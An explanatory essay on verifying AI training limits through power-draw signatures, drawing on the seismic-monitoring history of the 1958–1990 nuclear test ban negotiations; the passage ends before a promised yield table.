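# Unexplained compute and energy signatures: telling prohibited from benign activity without site inspection

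## What a remote signature can and cannot show

In arms control, a signature is a physical trace of an activity that an outsider can measure, such as the seismic waves from an explosion, the heat of a reactor or the electricity flowing into a building. States use these traces to check whether others are keeping an agreement, but an innocent event can leave the same trace as a violation. Diplomats trying to ban nuclear tests faced this problem in 1958, because a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. The same problem arises with the agreements researchers have since proposed to limit the training of large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which run in data centres whose power use can be detected from outside. A signature is unexplained when a site's declared activity does not account for it.

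### A load that doubles in a week

Suppose a known data centre draws 65 megawatts (MW) one Monday and 130 MW the next, and its owner has declared nothing. The building holds specialised chips, typically graphics processors such as Nvidia's H100, and the cooling and electrical equipment that keep them running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so the extra load would power roughly 50,000 of them. The chips are used for training and inference. Training computes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference runs the finished model to serve users.

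Most proposals for an agreement focus on training and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. A US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. It reports that four set a limit above which training is prohibited, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

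An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and training runs commonly reach about half of that peak, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, 50,000 chips complete about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a week. They would break the two stricter limits within days but would need about fifteen months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Newer chips would reach these totals sooner on the same power, since performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year on Scher and Thiergart's figures. So a week of extra load may or may not be a violation, even if every added chip is training.

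And the chips may not be training at all. At least four explanations fit the doubled load:

- **A prohibited training run** would hold its chips near full power for days or months. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, liken training, seen hour by hour, to a large and steady industrial load. Seen second by second it is much less steady. Power can fall towards an idle floor of 20 to 25% and recover just as fast when the chips stop together to exchange results or save their progress.
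- **A surge of customers** would raise the inference load, which follows people's habits. It rises and falls with the day and the week and jumps irregularly with events. One week of data shows the daily cycle well enough, but only a single weekly one.
- **New halls coming on line** would show as steps, one for each hall that the operator switches on, and satellite images would probably have caught the construction months before. This explains where the power goes and leaves open what the new chips are doing with it.
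- **A cooling fault** would raise the power without any added computation.

The cooling fault is the easiest explanation to dismiss, because it could account for a rise of a few megawatts but hardly for a doubling. Mughees and colleagues assume that a facility uses 1.1 to 1.2 times the energy that reaches its computing equipment, which leaves about 9 to 17% of the total for cooling and electrical losses. On a 65 MW site, that is between 6 and 11 MW. For a fault to add another 65 MW, this overhead would have to grow seven- to twelvefold.

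The other three explanations are harder to distinguish, partly because they can all be true at once. An operator might open a new hall, rent half of it to a company with a popular chatbot and start a training run in the rest.

### Detection, identification and attribution

Terms from nuclear test monitoring help describe how much a remote reading has established. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) treats signatures as the basis for a chain of inferences, in which analysts detect an event, locate it, identify it as an explosion, and then work out whether it was nuclear and who caused it. Under the National Academies glossary to that study, detecting an event does not show that it was an explosion, and identifying an explosion does not show that it was nuclear.

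Three of these terms carry over to data centres with small changes. Detection means noticing that something happened, which is complete in the case above because nobody disputes the extra 65 MW. Identification means telling what kind of thing it was, which here would require showing that the chips are training and not serving customers. Attribution means tying it to a particular actor and activity, which would require showing whose training run it is and whether it exceeds what the agreement allows.

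Analysts rely on attribution more here than under a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Any nuclear explosion breaks such a ban, so once analysts know that a blast was nuclear, they only need to identify who was responsible. But training is lawful below the threshold, and two runs on the same chips can look identical from outside even if only one is licensed. Locating the data centre doesn't establish who ran the training either, because the centre may rent its chips to many firms.

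The test ban treaty's monitoring organisation in Vienna detects and locates events. The member states kept responsibility for identifying and attributing those events and for judging compliance.

The size of a power load may not even show whether it comes from AI. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site that draws a constant 10 MW, about what 10,000 H100s need by their figures. A utility would easily see the load, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and other data centres have the same high, flat demand. The US Energy Information Administration has counted 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, some with capacities of up to 500 MW.

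One natural response is to ask for a better sensor, and sometimes that works. A meter that reports once an hour misses the dips that training produces from second to second, and a faster meter records them. But where two causes leave the same trace, no gain in precision will separate them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this happens with electricity. They write the power that a machine draws at time *t* as

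P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P₀(t)

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation costs, and P₀ is everything else, including cooling and idle draw. The meter records only P. Take a chip that spends 300 watts on arithmetic. If an operation costs one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip is performing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If an operation costs half a picojoule, it is performing twice as many, and the reading is still 300 watts.

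The energy use r depends on the values the chip multiplies, the number format and the supply voltage. The operator controls all three, and a meter outside the chip cannot measure any of them separately. Different workloads can therefore produce the same power trace. This ambiguity remains in the analysis by Kimpson and colleagues, even though they set measurement noise to zero throughout. From a reading, the verifier (the party that checks compliance) can recover only a set of workloads that would each have produced it. The size of that set depends on the hardware and on what else the verifier knows.

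### How often an alarm is right

When a signal cannot settle the cause, it can still shift the odds. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the size of the shift. For a test that raises an alarm on suspicious events it reads

P(violation | alarm) = P(alarm | violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(alarm)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(alarm) counts alarms of both kinds, those that violations set off and those that innocent events set off.

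A test catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent events (its false-alarm rate). If 2 of 1,000 ambiguous events are violations, the test will flag, on average, 1.9 of the 2 violations and 49.9 of the 998 innocent events. Only about 2 of these roughly 52 alarms are real, or about 4%. People who hear that a test is "95% accurate" tend to expect about 95% of its alarms to be real, because they confuse the probability of an alarm given a violation with the probability of a violation given an alarm.

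The rule is easier to use in odds form. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on the mass screening of people, states that the odds of guilt after an alarm equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the prior odds are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499, and the likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. Multiplying them gives odds of 19 to 499, which is the same 4% probability. For an alarm from a single test to be as likely right as wrong, the test's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

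The probability that an alarm reflects a violation depends heavily on how common violations are (the base rate) and on whether a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm.

| Violations per 1,000 events | Alarms from one test | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance if two independent tests both raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 59 | 16% | 78% |
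| 50 | 95 | 50% | 95% |
| 200 | 230 | 83% | 99% |

The second test greatly strengthens the evidence because the likelihood ratios multiply (19 × 19 = 361). Requiring both alarms slightly lowers sensitivity, from 95% of violations caught with one test to about 90% with two.

The figures in the last column assume that the two tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. A thermal camera above the data centre would not meet this condition, because it measures heat from the same electricity that the power meter has already counted, and a surge of customers would trigger both. If the second test also flags half of the innocent events that the first flagged, the chance of a real violation after two alarms, in the top row, is about 7% instead of 42%. A customs record of chip imports or a report from an employee would add more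 evidence, because these fail for other reasons.

Nobody knows which row applies to AI. No agreement limiting training has operated yet, so there is no record of violations from which to estimate a base rate, and an analyst has to assume one. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) argued that this kind of assumption mattered for US–Soviet treaties. Two governments, or two factions within one, can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether a treaty partner has cheated, because they started from different expectations.

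O'Neill's main result is that a better test can leave its user less sure after an alarm. This can happen because the base rate depends partly on the verification system, since a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. In his game-theoretic model, an inspected state decides whether to violate and an observer decides whether to accuse. In his example, a poor test catches 30% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of innocent behaviour. The state then cheats 53% of the time, and an alarm is right 63% of the time. A better test catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of innocent behaviour. Cheating falls to 12%, and an alarm is right only half of the time. The user is still better off, because there is far less cheating. O'Neill chose the numbers to illustrate this possibility and didn't mean them as predictions, but the example is a reason not to judge a monitoring system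 by how conclusive its alarms are.

An alarm that is correct only 4% of the time is still useful. It raises the chance of a violation from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 27 and cuts the number of cases worth a closer look from 1,000 to 52. That may be enough to justify asking the owner about the activity, though it would be weak support for an accusation.

### The means of checking, and how much access each one takes

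A verifier usually starts from a party's declarations of what it has and what it does. Baker and colleagues divide checking these declarations into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of computing power were what the party claimed. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The doubled load belongs to the second task, at a known site.

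National technical means are a state's own tools for remote monitoring, such as satellites and seismometers, which need no access to the other side's territory. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the phrase to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and it became standard in later US–Soviet agreements. On-site inspection sends in outside inspectors. Routine inspections cover declared sites. Another party can demand a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation, even at a site the host never declared. Hosts usually have unrelated secrets, and managed access rules let them shield these while inspectors check the suspected activity. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections.

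One of the six, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), explicitly links power use to inspection. Scher and colleagues expect that an in-person inspection should be straightforward once a facility is found to use anomalously high power, and they note that anyone inside a data centre will see at once that it is one. This works well for a suspicious warehouse that might conceal chips, but seeing the chips at a known data centre does not reveal what they are computing. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and keeping more intrusive checks or a precautionary shutdown for later.

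Sources disagree about which of these categories power monitoring belongs in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists it under national technical means because a state could obtain grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Koopmanschap and Barten say it needs the utility's cooperation. They reserve "unilateral" for satellites and note that even surveillance aircraft need access to the other side's airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten's classification seems safer for planning, since a state under suspicion can withhold or falsify its utility records.

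A trusted meter, one that the verifier owns and the operator cannot falsify, requires still more access because someone has to install it on the premises. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but measuring individual chips precisely could require altering the servers to fit thousands of devices, one between each chip and its power supply. The meters need packaging that resists or reveals tampering. Inspectors may also have to look for hidden power cables and for backup generators that bypass the meter, and to read the logs on site under the owner's supervision.

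"Without site inspection" can therefore describe quite different arrangements. For the doubled load, satellite images would show new buildings and cooling equipment. The utility's records would add hourly power use, which is enough to look for a daily pattern. Detecting the dips in power during a training run requires a fast meter at the site, and a state that agrees to one has already let inspectors onto the site at least once.

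## Earthquakes and explosions in the test ban talks, 1958–1963

Disagreement over how much access a monitoring state needs first held up a treaty in the nuclear test ban talks that opened in Geneva in 1958. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been testing mostly in the atmosphere, and public alarm at radioactive fallout pushed them towards a ban. Western governments wanted a control system before they signed anything, because they thought a closed society could test in secret. The Soviet government wanted the ban first and suspected that early inspections would help American espionage, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical disputes over a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT). President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out what instruments could detect. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet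 leader, objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed in May 1958 to send experts.

### What the experts thought a network could do

The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. For explosions in the air and the oceans, the delegates could check several kinds of evidence against one another, including pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. But a deep underground test traps its debris, and the only signals that reach distant instruments are seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

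The delegates accepted one way to tell earthquakes from explosions. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so when the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, arrives, the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. Under this "first motion" test, a clear initial drop at one station rules out an explosion, but a rise at every station doesn't confirm one, because there may have been no instrument where the ground dropped. As a result, Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA later released, nobody could positively identify a deep underground explosion, even a large one, without on-site inspection, because the state responsible could always claim it was an earthquake.

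The network's main job was therefore to clear earthquakes, and its size depended on the smallest event it had to handle. The delegates measured an event by the size, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), of the explosion that would shake the ground equally hard. They agreed that clearing 90% of earthquakes required a strong first motion at five or more stations. American physicists calculated that doing this for events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 and wanted existing earthquake observatories to fill the gaps. Western delegates refused, because switching a few wires in a seismograph reverses the recorded motion and makes an explosion look like an earthquake.

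William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise system designed to detect explosions down to five kilotons. It would have 160 to 170 control posts on land and about 10 ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with a staff of 30 or more. The conference adopted the proposal and presented its conclusions in the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958).

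The delegates expected this network to identify about 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 unidentified events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The network would also detect underground one-kiloton explosions but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes.

Inspectors would have to deal with the remainder, which Scoville expected to be hard. They would search the suspect area for fresh shafts, tunnels and signs of instruments, and might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample to prove a violation. He still thought the system would deter cheating if inspectors also visited the sites of some smaller events at random. The delegates accepted inspection in principle but did not settle who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event inspected, while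 the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member nation.

### How new tests changed the estimate

The experts had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. American scientists said a station in Alaska, 3,700 km away, had recorded it. Richards and Zavales note that the same day's record contained many signals of similar size.

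In October 1958 the United States fired another series, Hardtack II, whose underground shots included Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (about 20). In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the results made the problem much harder. American seismologists had concluded that the stations nearest Rainier gave unusually large readings, and they cut its estimated magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down the magnitude scale, so if an explosion of a given size shakes the ground less than expected, there are more earthquakes it could be mistaken for.

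First motion also proved harder to read than expected. The experts had assumed that it was reliable when the first swing was twice as large as the background noise. The new records suggested that the swing had to be three times as large, so fewer stations would give a usable reading. By the new American estimate, the Geneva network would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

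In 1959 the Panel on Seismic Improvement, which the President's science adviser had appointed, proposed ways to recover some of the Geneva system's expected ability to tell earthquakes from explosions. It observed that the system relied mainly on the direction of the first P-wave, and recommended that analysts also use slower waves that travel along the surface. The panel thought this would identify at least 25% of events of five kilotons or more as earthquakes. It also proposed larger groups of seismometers at each post and a dense grid of unmanned stations between posts.

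Soviet negotiators refused for months to consider the Hardtack data. When the two sides' scientists met in late 1959, they could not agree on what the data meant. The historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they fitted different lines through much the same readings. With M for magnitude and Y for the yield in kilotons, the two fits were

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

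Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons the two lines give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. By the rule of thumb above, that difference alone means about three and a half times as many earthquakes to sort through at the lower magnitude. The American delegation estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide exceeded the one-kiloton level. The Soviet delegation first estimated 7,400 and finally 3,000.

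Much of the dispute concerned which readings to use. Soviet scientists left out stations roughly 1,000 to 2,500 km from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and this raised the average magnitude. The Americans insisted on using every station. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality throughout, but found no evidence that either delegation disbelieved its own arguments. The Americans also presented a calculation that firing a bomb in a large underground cavity could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

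Romney's estimate turned out to be far too high. By the early 1970s, with better methods, the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion was about zero a year, according to Richards and Zavales. But negotiators at the time had reason to be cautious. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton device, in a New Mexico salt formation. Its signals were stronger than expected, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it. Seismologists then misjudged its location, estimating that it was about 130 km deep when it was about 350 metres deep. Soviet negotiators had proposed in 1960 to exempt anything deeper than 60 km from inspection, so under their rules Gnome would have passed as an earthquake. The site also lay outside the 200 square kilometres that those rules would have opened to a search.

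### From twenty inspections to seven

Since instruments would leave some events unexplained, the negotiators turned to how many of them inspectors could visit. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which it then equated with about 20 kilotons, and to inspect 30% of the unidentified events. That came to about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government proposed three that August, according to a chronology in Time magazine. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer, saying the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies".

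The United States asked for fewer inspections as seismic estimates improved. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) reproduces a letter in which Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, described his talks with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean wrote that the earlier American formula had been one inspection for every five unidentified events. That meant 12 inspections if the Soviet Union had 60 such events a year, as its scientists claimed, and 20 if it had 100. In November 1962 he told Kuznetsov that new research allowed a figure nearer eight to ten. Kuznetsov rejected any scientific ratio and held to two or three.

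The two governments then disagreed about what Dean had said. In December, just after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy believing that Dean had offered two to four on-site inspections a year, and accepted two or three. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven. The Soviet offer remained at two or three, usually reported as three.

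The American government wanted inspections for assurance. At a March hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained that it needed them more than Moscow did because the Soviet Union was a closed country with vast, thinly populated regions. Soviet officials could learn a good deal about American testing from the openness of American society and some espionage. Rusk conceded that Moscow might therefore see on-site inspection as a one-sided concession.

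For the Soviet government, each inspection was mainly a risk. If it never tested, every inspection would send foreigners to the site of an earthquake, and some of those sites might be near military installations. Kennedy acknowledged this danger and offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the inspectors' journey, as long as they could confirm their location and search the agreed area freely. He rejected Khrushchev's suggestion to limit inspections to earthquake zones, because a tremor where earthquakes are rare would be especially suspicious. Khrushchev answered in January that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered a quota only to reach agreement.

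### What a quota buys

If one hidden test lies among N ambiguous events in a year and inspectors choose q of the events at random, the chance that they visit the test is q/N. With 70 events, the chance is 10% for 7 inspections and about 4% for 3.

These odds look poor for the inspectors, but they improve if the violator tests repeatedly. With k hidden tests among the N events, the chance of visiting at least one of them is

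P = 1 − C(N − k, q) ÷ C(N, q)

where C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q events from N. The fraction is the share of all possible choices that miss every test. For small k, the result is close to 1 − (1 − q/N)ᵏ. Under a quota of 7 in 70, two tests face a 19% chance that inspectors visit at least one, five tests face 42% and ten face 68%.

Better remote data shrink the pool of unexplained events. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the senators how his staff had tried this on an average year of Soviet events, starting with about 170. They removed those under the sea, those too deep to be explosions and those whose first motion was downward. That left 30 to 40 that seriously worried them, of which only 10 to 15 reached magnitude 4.75. The table applies the formula to pools of these sizes, with the round figure of 70 for comparison.

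| Events in the pool | 7 inspections, one test | 7 inspections, five tests | 3 inspections, one test | 3 inspections, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (all events) | 4% | 19% | 2% | 9% |
| 70 (example) | 10% | 42% | 4% | 20% |
| 35 (most suspicious) | 20% | 70% | 9% | 38% |
| 12 (most suspicious, magnitude 4.75 or more) | 58% | over 99% | 25% | 84% |

Cutting the pool from 70 to 35 raises the chance of inspecting a single hidden test as much as doubling the quota would, without sending more inspectors into the country. However, the figures in the lower rows hold only if the hidden test stays in the pool. If the sorting discards half of all hidden tests along with half of the earthquakes, the chance of visiting a single test falls from 20% back to 10%. A violator who knew the sorting criteria would try to design a test that would be discarded. Fisher's answer was to keep the right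 to inspect any of the 170 events, so that the Soviet government could not know which ones the Americans would choose.

The table also gives the chance of a visit, not of a discovery. If inspectors at the right site found proof only half the time, a 10% chance of a visit would mean a 5% chance of exposure. Dean also doubted that a government could use its whole quota. He told Kuznetsov that it would want to keep one inspection in reserve for the rest of the year, and that after using one of three it would face a great debate about using the others.

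### A technical or a political number

American officials presented their figure for inspections as scientific. Eisenhower's government had insisted that a quota rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities", in a document from his presidential library reproduced by the advocacy group ICAAD. The claim had some basis in 1963. Fisher testified that the estimated number of Soviet seismic events had fallen from about 420 a year to 170, and cutting twenty inspections in the same proportion gives about eight.

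The ratio was harder to justify scientifically. Dean's ratio of one in five gives six to eight inspections if applied to the 30 to 40 most suspicious events, but 34 if applied to all 170. In 1960 the ratio had been 30%, for larger events only. American officials could derive seven inspections from the data only after deciding which events to count and what share of them to visit. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even people within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the committee, complained that a man counted as a patriot if he supported more than a certain number and as soft on communism if he supported fewer.

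The Soviet figure of three had no seismic basis. Khrushchev thought the right number was zero and treated anything above it as a concession. In a joint letter to him in April, Kennedy and Macmillan attributed the gap between three and seven to "two different lines of reasoning" (Kennedy and Macmillan, 1963, reproduced in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*).

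Seismologists could estimate the odds that a given quota of inspections would reach a hidden test, but whether those odds were good enough depended on what a few such tests would be worth to the Soviet military. If seven of 70 ambiguous events were tests, a quota of seven inspections would give a better than even chance of visiting at least one. With a quota of three, it would take fifteen tests to give inspectors a better than even chance. If a useful weapons programme needed twenty tests, the chances would be 92% with a quota of seven and 64% with a quota of three. If it needed only two, they would be 19% and 8%, and neither quota would give much assurance. Rusk's own standard was that any violation escaping detection must be too small to affect the military balance substantially. Applying that standard required a judgment about weapons and risk, so the quota was to that extent a political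 decision, though it drew on technical estimates. Mark Daley has since drawn a similar lesson for limits on AI in War on the Rocks.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

A compromise at five inspections might not have been enough, because the two sides had not agreed on who would join the teams, how they would travel or how large an area they could search. Rusk told the senators that even a hundred inspections would give no assurance if the arrangements were bad. The Soviet government wanted to fix the number before discussing procedures, and the Americans wanted the reverse. In their April letter, Kennedy and Macmillan called this an impasse and raised the idea of a quota spread over several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month in Papers Past, put the quota at 30 inspections in seven years, slightly more than four a year,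 but attributed the figure only to unnamed sources.

Soviet-bloc negotiators also argued that inspection had become unnecessary. Rusk had testified that stations outside the Soviet Union could now "detect" underground explosions inside it. A speaker at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva quoted him to support the claim that states could both detect and identify tests by national means, though his words supported only the claim about detection.

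Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive ban would probably have failed there even if the negotiators had found an inspection quota the Soviet government could accept. Opponents could object to the quota and argue that small tests might escape notice and that larger ones might be muffled.

A partial ban covering the atmosphere, the oceans and space required no agreement on control posts or inspections, because each government believed it could monitor those environments well enough with its own instruments. It would also end most of the fallout that had made testing unpopular. Western governments had proposed such a ban in August 1962, but the Soviet government rejected it because it permitted underground tests. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban in those three environments, and for the first time he did not also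 ask for a moratorium on underground tests.

Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, went to Moscow that month with instructions to try for a comprehensive treaty and settle for a partial one. His delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, but his hosts said the Soviet seismologists were away or unavailable. Harriman gave up on a comprehensive treaty after a few days. The negotiators agreed on a text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It bans underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's territory, and it contains no verification provisions.

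The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground test programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. These tests gave seismologists the recordings that the experts of 1958 had lacked.

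## Better instruments and disputed readings, 1963–1990

Because the underground tests after 1963 took place mostly at known sites, seismologists could compare hundreds of events they knew were explosions with the earthquakes that the same instruments recorded every day. They could dismiss most events without studying the shape of the signal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, put over 90% of Soviet seismic events in this group, because they were too deep for a nuclear test or in an implausible place for one. Analysts could confidently identify any event deeper than 15 km as an earthquake. The remaining events were shallow and in places where someone might have dug a shaft. Seismologists classified these by comparing two kinds of wave.

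### Two magnitudes for one event

A seismic event has several magnitudes, one for each kind of wave that seismologists measure. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from P-waves that vibrate about once a second and travel through the Earth's interior. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from slower waves that travel along the surface, with about 20 seconds between crests. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. When an explosion and an earthquake have the same mb, the explosion usually has the smaller Ms.

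The main reason is the size of the source. According to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), an underground explosion pushes on the walls of a small cavity and is over almost at once, while an earthquake breaks rock along a much larger fault. A large, slow source puts more of its energy into long waves. Rock sliding along a fault also produces surface waves more readily than rock moving outward from a point. Stevens and Day (1985), in *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, estimated that the difference in wavelengths adds about 0.5 magnitude units to the gap between earthquakes and explosions for large events, and that the difference in motion adds about 0.35 on average. Together these make an earthquake's surface waves about seven times as large as those of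 an explosion with equal P-waves.

Plotting surface-wave magnitude (Ms) against body-wave magnitude (mb) was an advance on the first-motion test of 1958, which could identify earthquakes but not explosions. Large earthquakes and large explosions form two separate groups on the plot, so analysts can identify an event that falls clearly in one group without visiting the site. A few explosions in Nevada fall between the groups.

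The method weakens as events get smaller. Small earthquakes are also compact sources, and Stevens and Day found that the contribution from wavelength vanishes below about mb 4.5. Near that size, surface waves also become hard to detect from outside the country, and signals from other events mask 10% to 20% of them. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the method works better on small earthquakes than on small explosions, because an explosion's surface waves are the first to disappear into the noise. An event with no detected surface waves may therefore be either an explosion or a small earthquake.

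The comparison also rests more on experience than on theory. The test ban organisation's data centre in Vienna uses it as one of four ways to screen out earthquakes. Yet North Korea's first three announced tests had larger surface waves than other explosions of similar mb. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion (2015)* takes this as a sign that seismologists do not fully understand why the method works.

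Mining blasts pose a different problem, because a chemical explosion is physically much the same kind of seismic source as a nuclear one. In the 1980s about 20 American mines regularly fired blasts of around 0.2 kilotons. Mining companies usually set off a large blast as a rapid series of small charges, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the highest-frequency vibrations. Analysts can clear the event as benign if they find this pattern, but its absence doesn't rule out a mine, since some companies fire the whole charge at once.

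Even so, remote monitoring had improved greatly. The experts of 1958 had wanted stations inside the Soviet Union to identify events of five kilotons. Thirty years later the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a network entirely outside the country could identify events of about one kiloton, if nobody tried to hide them. In 1985 an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away, with a signal about thirty times as large as the noise.

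The possibility of deliberate concealment raised the question of access again. Firing a bomb in a large enough cavity can make low-frequency seismic waves up to 70 times smaller than normal, but higher-frequency waves only 7 to 10 times smaller. Digging such a cavity in secret for a test above ten kilotons was not feasible, so the Office of Technology Assessment thought stations outside the Soviet Union and other national means were enough to monitor tests of that size. For tests between one or two kilotons and ten, it wanted stations throughout the Soviet Union and rules for large chemical explosions, possibly with inspections. Below that range, it found no convincing evidence that analysts could identify a muffled test even with a dense network inside the country. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes*, a more recent study in a volcanic region, also relies on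 nearby instruments. It reports identifying at least 98% of explosions with at most 6.3% false alarms when at least 16 local stations contributed, and poorer results with four or fewer.

### Reading a yield from a magnitude

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Disputes about events at declared test sites were then over how large an explosion was, rather than whether a nuclear explosion had occurred.

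To estimate a yield, seismologists first record explosions whose yields they know and fit a line through the results:

mb = a + b log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons and a and b depend on the place. They then use the line in reverse, reading an unknown yield from a measured magnitude. American seismologists had fitted theirs mainly to explosions in Nevada.

Nevada is a poor guide to Kazakhstan. The western United States is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy in passing P-waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk, stands on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces larger P-waves at a distant station if it goes off in Kazakhstan. The National Academies give these lines for the two places:

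Nevada: mb = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y

East Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y

For a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada line gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 = 2.59, or a yield of about 390 kilotons, more than twice the treaty limit. The Kazakhstan line gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.77 = 2.14, or about 140 kilotons, which is within the limit. The lines apply to yields below 150 kilotons, so the 390 figure is an extrapolation. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 5.74 in Nevada and 6.13 in Kazakhstan.

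Seismologists call that difference, here nearly 0.4, the magnitude bias. It makes small tests easier to detect in Kazakhstan, where a magnitude of 4.5 corresponds to about one kiloton, compared with about five in Nevada. For large tests, it can make a lawful explosion look like a violation. Similarly, in power monitoring, the amount of computation that a power reading implies depends on how much energy the chip uses per operation.

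The US government did not use a separate Kazakhstan line. It subtracted a correction from the magnitude and then read the yield from the Nevada formula, so the size of the correction largely decided whether the Soviet Union appeared to be complying. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions as

log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

The table applies it to magnitudes of 6.1 and 6.2, about the highest that the Soviet site produced under the treaty. Yields are in kilotons, rounded to the nearest five.

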